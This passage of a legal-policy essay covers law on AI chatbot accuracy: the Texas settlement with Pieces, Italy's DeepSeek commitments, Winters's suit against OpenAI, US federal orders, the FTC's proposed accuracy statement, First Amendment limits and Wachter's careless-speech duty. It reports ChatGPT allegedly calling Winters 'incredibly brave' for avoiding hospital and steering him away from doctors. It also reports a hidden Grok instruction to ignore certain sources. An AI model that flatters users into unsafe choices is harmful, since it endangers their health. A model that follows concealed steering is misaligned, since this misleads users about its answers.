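Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it when the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company's advertising. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company's advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below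 one in 100,000. These are the same number, so the claims meant little to anyone who did not know how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe".

Such a low rate is also hard to prove. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours.

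The Texas Attorney General concluded that Pieces's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The legal basis was the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer law that doesn't mention AI. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. According to State AG Report, Pieces has to disclose in its marketing what its figures mean, how it calculates them and any known risk of error. Instead of explaining the figures, it can have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

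Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate. No court decided who was right. The agreement lasts five years, until 2029, although the attorney general can end it early at the company's request.

The settlement does not set a maximum error rate. If the software's true rate had been one in 1,000, Pieces could have complied by publishing that figure, without changing the software.

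### DeepSeek's missing warning

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). The authority alleged that DeepSeek had not told users clearly enough that its models could produce inaccurate, misleading or invented information, according to *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM. The only notice in the chat window described answers as AI-generated and "for reference only", and it was not in Italian. The competition authority did not accuse DeepSeek of giving any particular user a false answer.

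DeepSeek replied that no developer could eliminate hallucinations and that it was already taking technical measures against them, including retrieval. In December 2025 the authority closed the case in return for binding commitments. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a legal commentary on the decision, describes them:

- a permanent banner in Italian below the text box, telling users that answers may contain inaccuracies and that they should always verify them;
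- a further banner in the conversation when someone asks about legal, medical or financial matters;
- a notice on the registration page and an Italian translation of the terms and conditions;
- work to reduce hallucinations, by filtering training data more carefully, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving priority to reputable sources in searches.

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had also closed cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI. All three companies added permanent warnings, and the authority did not find that any of them had broken the law. They could be fined if they failed to keep their commitments. GALA reports that DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out, while The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova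 AI* reports 120 days. Both periods have since passed.

As the authority summarises the companies' commitments, only DeepSeek's include making the model more accurate. This is a duty of means, because DeepSeek promised to invest in better technology but not to reach a particular error rate. The authority acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent hallucinations entirely.

Two Italian regulators also disagreed in this case about which law applies. The communications regulator, AGCOM, declined to give an opinion because it considered DeepSeek an intermediary service under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The competition authority rejected that view because DeepSeek's search function is optional and, without it, the answer comes from the model alone. It added that the Act leaves consumer law intact in any case, so a company could face both regulators over the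 same chatbot.

### A pastor's lawsuit over medical advice

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in July 2026. No court has tested his allegations, which appear in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

Winters had chronic gut and prostate problems and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 ChatGPT was suggesting supplement doses, and Winters says it advised him to see a professional less often the more he used it.

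In June 2025 he had several severe dizzy spells, one of them while preaching. ChatGPT attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT answered that he was being "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. His doctors thought the clots had developed because he had moved so little. They doubted that he had dysautonomia and suggested that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness.

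#### What Winters has to prove

Winters makes eight claims, most of which depend on product liability, negligence or consumer law. Under California law, a product's design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A claimant does not have to show that the maker was careless. Winters therefore needs the court to accept that ChatGPT is a product, a step the Hangzhou court refused to take.

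He also argues that OpenAI failed to warn him adequately. The interface carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Winters calls the notice "small, meager" and says it did not indicate that the chatbot might produce dangerous treatment plans or discourage people from seeing a doctor.

Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, relying partly on a California law against AI systems that imply they hold a health licence. That law took effect in January 2026, about six months after his injury, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it in his case.

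Causation may be the hardest part. Emergency staff examined Winters after he fell ill in church and told him his condition appeared stable. His wife is a nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and that ChatGPT should never replace medical care. Winters says he ignored the people around him because ChatGPT's replies encouraged him to.

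#### What he wants the court to order

Winters is asking for damages and changes to OpenAI's products. ChatGPT would have to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help, refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, and carry fuller warnings. OpenAI would also have to suspend ChatGPT Health, its specialised health service, until independent auditors found it safe.

The refusals would prevent bad medical advice by stopping ChatGPT from answering, not by making its answers more accurate. They would also prevent good advice to people who have trouble getting a doctor to listen, as Winters did.

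ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes an Oxford Internet Institute study in which chatbots given the full clinical details identified the condition in 94% of cases. But when more than 1,200 people consulted chatbots about such cases, they chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with an ordinary web search. Much of the problem was that users left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them. An answer can mislead someone whose most important symptom never came up, even if every sentence in it is true. A duty that only required each statement to be true would not cover this failure, but a court applying negligence law can consider the whole conversation.

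By late July 2026 the court had grouped Winters's case with other lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT, including one by the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs. Winters also demands that OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, but this would change little for current users because the company retired the model in February 2026.

### Correcting the claim instead of the product

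A company that has misled people about its product's accuracy can comply with the law by improving the product or by claiming less for it. Claiming less is usually much cheaper, so a case about misleading claims can end with people better informed but the product no more reliable.

| Case | Alleged wrong | Remedy | Must the answers become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Careless false advice about a refund | Damages | No, but repeating the error could cost more |
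| Pieces | Misleading error rates in advertising | Disclosure or an independent audit | No |
| DeepSeek | No clear warning about hallucinations | Warnings and technical work | DeepSeek must work on it, with no set error rate |
| Winters | Unsafe design, poor warnings and dangerous advice | Undecided; he wants damages, refusals, warnings and a suspension | Undecided |

Pieces fits this pattern best. DeepSeek mostly fits it too, despite the promised technical work, since most of its commitments concern warnings and notices.

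A lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed against Character.AI in May 2026 could end in a similar way. ArentFox Schiff report that the state alleges the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals, with one giving an invented licence number. The company could fix that by stopping the chatbots from claiming to be licensed, without changing their health advice.

Disclosure can improve accuracy indirectly if customers use the information. A hospital that knows the true error rates of two products can buy the better one. But the Pieces settlement gives companies a reason not to publish error rates, since a company that advertises no figure cannot be accused of misstating one. Italy's approach partly addresses this problem by treating a company's failure to mention hallucinations as potentially misleading. However, it requires only a general warning, which doesn't help customers compare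 products.

Moffatt is an exception to the pattern because Air Canada had to pay damages for the chatbot's false answer, and correcting its advertising would not have reduced the amount. The airline could also easily prevent a repeat, since it writes its own fare policy and could limit the chatbot to quoting it.

The incentive is weaker than it looks, because few people will pursue a small claim for as long as Moffatt did. Suppose a chatbot wrongly promises 1,000 customers a refund of C$650 each. Honouring every promise would cost the company C$650,000. If only one customer in 50 pursues a claim, the company pays C$13,000, which may be less than the cost of fixing the chatbot.

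A case involving serious injury can also require more than disclosure. Winters argues that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already had software that could block other dangerous requests. If a court agreed, a better warning might not be enough, though this would not help the student who was given the wrong treaty date.

### The argument over warnings

Warnings are cheap, and a company can add them within weeks without making its chatbot refuse questions it could have answered correctly. They also let users, who know what an answer is for, decide whether to rely on it. Someone settling a bet about a treaty may reasonably accept a small risk of error that would be unacceptable in a medicine dose. A regulator who orders a warning does not have to decide which statements are true. Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings about errors help people spot hallucinations.

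The main objection to relying on warnings is that they leave checking to people who use a chatbot to avoid that work. The Munich court made a similar point about Google's overviews. As chatbots improve, users must check more answers to find each error. A user who checks everything will find an error about every ten checks if one answer in ten is wrong, but only about every 100 checks if one in 100 is wrong. At three minutes per check, 100 checks take five hours. Most people will sensibly stop long before then, so few will follow an instruction to "always verify".

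DeepSeek's extra banner for legal, medical and financial questions is more sensible, because it asks for attention where mistakes cost most.

Users also need an independent source to check answers against. Winters says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need professional care, which meant he was checking with the same system that had made the mistake.

Warnings can also reduce a provider's incentive to pay for a more accurate model, if they protect it from liability almost as well as that model would. They helped OpenAI defeat Walters's defamation claim, and the Hangzhou court counted them in the provider's favour.

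Relying on a warning is easiest to justify when the user can easily check the answer and little depends on it. The student can look up the treaty in an encyclopedia in a minute. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answer against its own policy once for every customer, so it made little sense to leave the checking to Moffatt. Winters would have had to go to hospital to check his answer properly, and he says ChatGPT persuaded him not to go.

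## The United States: federal policy on "truthful outputs" and the limits set by free speech

The United States has no federal law that requires chatbots to be accurate. But since July 2025, the federal government has required the language models it buys to be truthful, opposed state laws that it thinks make AI less truthful, and proposed treating some distorted answers as consumer deception. These measures mostly concern companies that distort answers on purpose. A law against ordinary mistakes would have to satisfy the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects many false statements.

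### Buying "truth-seeking" models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

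On its own, the truth-seeking principle reads like a duty of result, because a model "shall be truthful" and the order does not mention reasonable efforts. But the order also requires the guidance for agencies to account for technical limitations, so an agency is unlikely to cancel a contract over one wrong date. The principle applies only to requests for facts and analysis, so it does not cover fiction.

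The principles bind a company only through its contracts with the government. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the violation within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, so the same company can sell a less truthful model to other customers.

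All the examples in the order concern deliberate design. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images because its developer had trained it to prioritise diversity. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI output. Researchers study and argue about both, so when an official asks a chatbot what the evidence shows, a truthful answer may satisfy one principle but appear to violate the other.

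Vought (2025), director of the White House's budget office, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Self-evaluation gives vendors considerable influence over the results, which depend heavily on the test they choose.

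### The order against state AI laws

On the day the guidance came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which targets state regulation of AI. Its main example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI used for important decisions such as hiring and lending. The order claims this law might force models "to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently.

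The order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", but did not define a truthful output. It also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when the FTC Act preempts (overrides) such laws.

The phrase is hard to apply to the decisions that Colorado was regulating. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 10% of borrowers in one group and 20% in another will default. If both predictions are right, making the model predict 15% for everyone would make it wrong about both groups. But the 20% may come from old records in which staff noted the second group's late payments more strictly. Correcting for that would make the model more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance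 with Antidiscrimination Laws* relies on cases like the second to dispute that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Either can happen, and a regulator would need to examine the data to find out which.

Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. By then the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against it by Elon Musk's company xAI, and a federal court had temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. According to PPC Land (2026), the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and focuses on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. The FTC thinks the new version still "poses many of the same concerns".

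### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed its March deadline and released a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. The vote was 2–0, according to the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 July, according to the official record, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026). The record still listed no effective date at the end of August, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was calling the statement "proposed" on 19 August. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by December 2026.

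Adoption would not create a new legal duty. BCLP (2026), another law firm, describes a policy statement as the least binding form of agency guidance and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The statement would tell companies how the FTC intends to use a law it already enforces. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.
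2. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best and most accurate answer the technology allows. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
3. Users therefore reasonably expect a chatbot to pursue accuracy and whatever they have asked for.
4. A company that secretly steers its chatbot towards some other aim misleads them.
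5. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

The FTC gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" when answering a factual question. The developer's aim need not be ideological. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists changes made under political or public pressure, or to avoid liability, among the conduct that could cause concern. As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains in its comment, the FTC would not have to find anyone who was deceived. It would still have to show that the practice was likely to mislead reasonable customers.

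Ordinary hallucinations fall outside the theory, because a company whose chatbot makes errors may still have been trying to make it accurate. A company could break the law by misstating how often its chatbot hallucinates, as Texas accused Pieces of doing. Holland & Knight sees the same distinction in the FTC's wider AI enforcement, which has cut back on cases about what products can do while continuing to pursue false claims about them.

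The student's question about the Treaty of Tordesillas shows what this means in practice:

| Why the chatbot answers as it does | Is the answer false? | Deceptive on the FTC's theory? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the date as 1498 because its training left it unsure. | Yes | No |
| Its developer secretly trained it to add that the peoples of the Americas agreed to the treaty. | Yes | Probably |
| The developer did this but tells users so, prominently and repeatedly. | Yes | Probably not |
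| Its developer secretly trained it to leave out anything embarrassing to Portugal. | Not necessarily | Probably |

A provider could therefore break the law even if every sentence in its answers is true, and could avoid liability for deliberately false answers by being open about them.

The disclosure would have to be hard to miss. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would not accept a notice buried in the terms of service, and might not accept a single notice that later marketing contradicts. The notice would have to change what users expect. In the FTC's words, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it would have to make clear that the company "is prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". Few companies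 would want to tell users this, so the requirement might discourage the steering in practice.

### The case for the statement and the case against it

Users can't see how a company trained its chatbot or what hidden instructions it has added. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help, because it suggests that any errors are accidental. In February 2025, users discovered a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. While it was in place, anyone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation got an answer shaped by an aim they didn't know about.

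Some of the FTC's reasoning is also conventional. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another think tank, points out in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people use these systems for medical, legal and financial decisions, so the integrity of the answers is a consumer protection issue.

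The weakest step in the argument is the claim that users expect a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of any goal they haven't been told about. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the FTC does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The Grok episode shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't show what most users expect in less extreme cases.

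Critics also argue that there is no unsteered chatbot to use as a baseline. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems and what "accurate" means. A base model becomes a useful chatbot only after its developer trains it towards chosen aims. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) add that a model can be accurate in the statistical sense, meaning that it predicts text well, and still produce false statements about the world.

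This objection is strong against a general ban on steering, but it doesn't justify secretly inserting a falsehood. Cases between these two are harder, such as a chatbot that responds to a question about lethal doses with a crisis line number, putting safety ahead of the user's request. Most users probably expect that, but the FTC has not said how to distinguish routine safety training from ideological steering.

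### Can the FTC override state law?

The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state consumer laws, so the FTC relies on implied preemption. This applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

The FTC's own remedy undermines the claim that companies cannot obey both federal and Colorado law. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado and tell users that it has done so. A state law would directly conflict with federal law only if it required the change and prohibited disclosing it. Arnold & Porter expects states to make a similar argument, and thinks the FTC might reply that such laws still obstruct federal policy because companies would struggle to disclose the changes fully.

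The policy statement's form is another problem. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that the FTC would need a lengthy rulemaking to override state law. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, estimates that such a rule takes about seven years. It notes that a policy statement cannot preempt anything the Act does not already preempt, and expects the government to face "an uphill battle" in court.

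Congress has also declined to block state AI laws itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The vote makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted federal law to displace state law, though it doesn't determine what the FTC Act means.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so OpenAI may prohibit false statements in its own chatbot's output. A government has more freedom to set requirements for a chatbot it buys than to regulate other chatbots. If chatbot output counts as speech, courts would apply their strictest review to a law requiring accuracy from all providers.

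In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, had told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and nobody disputed that he was lying.

Four of the six justices held that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. They suggested that the government could have exposed the lie without a prosecution by publishing a list of medal holders. The other two applied a more lenient test and thought that a narrower law might be valid, for example one that required proof of harm. The three dissenters considered such lies worthless. The following year, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

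The government can still punish false statements in several established categories, but each requires more than falsity. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood that leads someone to act and suffer a loss as a result. Defamation requires damage to a reputation and normally fault, as Walters and Starbuck found. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood under oath about something that matters to the case. Misleading advertising is also unprotected, which is why the FTC bases its theory on what companies say about their chatbots rather than on the chatbots' answers.

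A chatbot's accidental error about a treaty date fits none of these categories. Alvarez lied on purpose and still won, so an accidental error should have at least as good a claim to protection if a court regards it as speech.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should count as speech.

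Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court could consider the issue. The judges in the Walters and Starbuck cases applied the constitutional rules on fault to chatbot output much as they would have to a newspaper.

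Users' right to receive information may matter more than whether a model can be a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights. By analogy, the student has an interest in reading a chatbot's answer about the treaty even if nobody at the company wrote or endorsed it.

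Providers can also argue that shaping a model is a form of expression. Fentonmiller cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expressive. But in *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether the same would be true if a platform's owners left the selection to an AI tool. In its comment to the FTC, the ACLU (2026) treats some uses of AI as protected speech or editorial activity and others as neither.

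If shaping a model is expression, free-speech protection is strongest for deliberate choices, which are what the FTC wants to police. The FTC leaves accidental errors alone, even though they express nobody's view. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgement. That is a good answer where a company advertises neutrality and secretly biases its product, but it is less convincing where the FTC has to infer a promise of neutrality from the mere fact that the product answers questions.

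The editorial argument is also risky for providers, because a company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own expression in one case will find it harder to deny responsibility for them in another.

### Three possible laws

If Congress prohibited chatbots from giving false answers and courts treated those answers as speech, the law would almost certainly fail, because it would punish falsity without requiring harm, knowledge or carelessness. It would also suppress true statements, since chatbots would decline more questions. A court would ask whether a milder measure could work, such as warnings or links to sources. The government's best argument would be that the output is not speech, a question *Garcia* leaves open.

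A much narrower prohibition might survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a prohibition would cover someone who sets up a chatbot to give the wrong polling day, but not a provider whose chatbot hallucinates one, because the provider did not intend to mislead voters.

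A duty to test chatbots and report their error rates is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A chatbot's error rate on a specified test of medicine doses would probably qualify as such information.

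The difficulty would be choosing the questions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought this forced them to take positions on contested political subjects. A test that marked answers about immigration or abortion as true or false would be open to the same objection, so a careful legislature would limit it to subjects such as doses, dates and quotations. The federal government might also object to a state version, because Executive Order 14365 requires the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

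Liability for proven harm fits *Alvarez* best, since the claimant has to show an injury, but it can still raise constitutional problems. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product and held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate, partly because such a duty would discourage publishing.

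The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains how to identify mushrooms, but it resembles a chart when it examines a user's photograph and replies that the mushroom is safe to eat. Courts will probably be more willing to impose liability in the second case, particularly if the law requires proof of carelessness.

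### Who would decide what is true?

Whoever enforces a duty of accuracy could use it against opinions they dislike. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the FTC's proposal on the ground that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Even honest officials could use the duty against views they reject, because people who are sincerely convinced of a disputed claim tend to see a chatbot that hedges about it as distorted.

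The federal measures give some grounds for this worry. The purchasing order's examples of distortion all concern race, sex or gender, and all point in one political direction. The FTC is supposed to have five members, no more than three from the same party, but Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025. Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are undefined, which would leave the remaining commissioners to decide what those terms mean. An FTC under a different president could use the same statement against a chatbot whose answers it thought too sceptical about climate change.

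Ohio tried something similar with political speech, banning false statements about candidates and having a state elections commission handle complaints. In 2010 Congressman Steven Driehaus complained about a planned billboard accusing him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for a health care law, and whether that law funded abortion was one of the main disputes of the campaign. Shortly before the election, a commission panel nevertheless found probable cause that the claim violated the ban. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2016, partly because the commission could damage a campaign before anyone had properly established what was true.

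One could reply that American courts and agencies already decide whether statements are true. Juries decide whether a newspaper told the truth about someone. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether evidence supports a drug company's claims about a medicine, and securities regulators sue companies for false statements about their profits. Few people think this has given the government control over truth in general.

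The FTC's dispute with POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, shows why such decisions are tolerable. The FTC found that the company's advertisements misled people by claiming that clinical research had shown the juice to treat or prevent heart disease and other illnesses. POM could see which statements were at issue, produce its studies and appeal to a court, where the FTC had to support its findings with evidence. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that many of the advertisements were deceptive, but rejected the FTC's requirement that POM have at least two randomised trials to support every future claim about disease.

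An accuracy rule for medicine doses could work in much the same way, because a provider accused of getting a dose wrong could point to the approved label. If the provider were accused of letting ideology distort its chatbot's account of the Spanish conquest, neither it nor the FTC would have a comparable standard to cite.

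## Proposals for a general duty of truthfulness, and the case against them

Most of the laws described so far don't require anyone to give the student a correct date for the Treaty of Tordesillas. Two academic proposals would change that. Wachter and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, want providers to have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, and want institutions to judge whether they do. Critics reply that pressing for accuracy would make people trust chatbots too much, that competition corrects errors better than regulators can, or that the law should concentrate on uses where errors do serious harm.

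### What careless speech includes

An answer to a factual question is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it has at least one of the defects that Wachter and colleagues list:

- factual errors or inventions;
- reliance on one viewpoint or school of thought where there are several;
- missing context that readers need to interpret it correctly;
- no sign of uncertainty where the evidence is thin;
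- no sources;
- references that are not based on the works they name;
- inaccurate summaries of a source.

Hallucination is narrower than careless speech because it requires a false or invented statement. Careless speech also requires no intent, unlike disinformation, which requires someone who intends to deceive. Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small errors and one-sided accounts that only an expert would notice.

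Oddly, some true statements are careless speech under this list. The wrong date, 1498, is careless, but so is the correct date, 1494, if the answer gives no source. A history of the treaty based only on Spanish and Portuguese chronicles could be careless even if every sentence in it were true. A court would struggle to decide whether a history represents enough viewpoints, which is harder than looking up a date.

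Wachter and colleagues think the worst harm is collective and builds up slowly, as errors pass from chatbots into reference works and then into the training data of later models. They compare this to the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English sentences word by word, and few people noticed. In January 2024 ChatGPT was still writing Scots as if it were English with an accent. In another example, models repeatedly make up the same software package name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

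The software example describes a real security risk, but the evidence for a general decline in knowledge is weaker. The teenager made those mistakes without a chatbot, and most experiments in which models got worse after training on AI-generated data involved images. Wachter and colleagues accept that nobody can yet measure the full harm.

### Truth duties in European law

Wachter and colleagues searched European law for existing duties to tell the truth and found no general one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to be protected from false content, and it declines to settle disputes about historical fact. The duties that do exist belong to particular sectors, professions or public bodies:

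| Field | Existing duty | Obstacle to applying it to chatbot providers |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Give reliable and accurate information | A provider would have to count as a journalist or publisher |
| Advertising | Do not mislead consumers | The duty falls on the advertiser who uses the chatbot |
| Archives and libraries | Keep accurate records | The rules are mostly national, and a provider is not an archive |
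| Research | Do not fabricate results | Key texts are not binding, and may cover a company's researchers but not its products |
| Schools | Teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way | The duty falls mainly on states |

Wachter and colleagues consider the duties of archives and libraries the most promising model among the duties linked to free expression, because people increasingly use chatbots to look things up. Extending such a duty would probably take new legislation, since human rights law binds states much more directly than companies. EU courts do let legislators restrict businesses in the public interest, and have upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible", for example. But Wachter and colleagues concede that preventing careless speech does not fit easily among the public interests that courts have recognised, such as health and financial stability.

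They also examined two EU liability laws under negotiation in 2024 and expected neither to help. The updated Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted that October, requires damage such as injury or property loss. The AI Liability Directive would have required proof of a specific harm, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The argument from Google's autocomplete

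Wachter and colleagues find a German case more encouraging. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after the chairman's name. Two lower courts rejected the claim, but in May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the suggestions infringed the chairman's personality rights.

Their argument builds on that decision as follows:

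1. Autocomplete drew on what other people had searched for, not on checked facts.
2. The court nevertheless thought users would expect a real connection between the name and the suggested words. It also held Google responsible for the suggestions, because Google's own software had produced them.
3. Chatbots likewise draw on other people's text, and developers design them to be helpful and convincing, so their users have a similar expectation.
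4. Courts could therefore hold providers responsible for careless speech.

The last step is the weak one, because the court protected the chairman's reputation, not users who wanted accurate suggestions. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the court might not protect people in the same way against harmless errors. The court also did not require Google to check suggestions in advance. Google had to act only after someone reported an infringement, and then had to prevent similar ones.

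The Munich judgment of 2026 on AI Overviews strengthens the third step. The court treated an overview as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that users could check the links. But it was also protecting the claimants' reputations. German courts have moved towards holding companies responsible for what their systems write about people, but neither ruling gives readers a claim over other factual errors, such as a wrong date for a treaty.

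### A duty to minimise careless speech

Wachter and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether language models have a duty to tell the truth, but they propose a duty to minimise careless speech. They think the way chatbots work makes some careless speech inevitable, so banning it outright would amount to banning general chatbots. The duty would apply to providers of general models, specialised models and commercial products built on either.

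According to the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, a summary for the public, providers would have to put truthfulness ahead of persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. Between them, the summary and the paper describe several tasks:

- disclose the training data and the model's limitations;
- explain how they fine-tune the model, including the use of human feedback;
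- build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output;
- draw on varied sources, instead of whatever appears most often in the training data;
- report on this work to public institutions and civil society, and consult local people on contentious subjects.

This is a duty of means. A provider would not break it merely because its chatbot answered 1498. A regulator would ask whether the chatbot had checked the date and shown how confident it was. A provider whose chatbot had done neither could be in breach even if the student got the right year.

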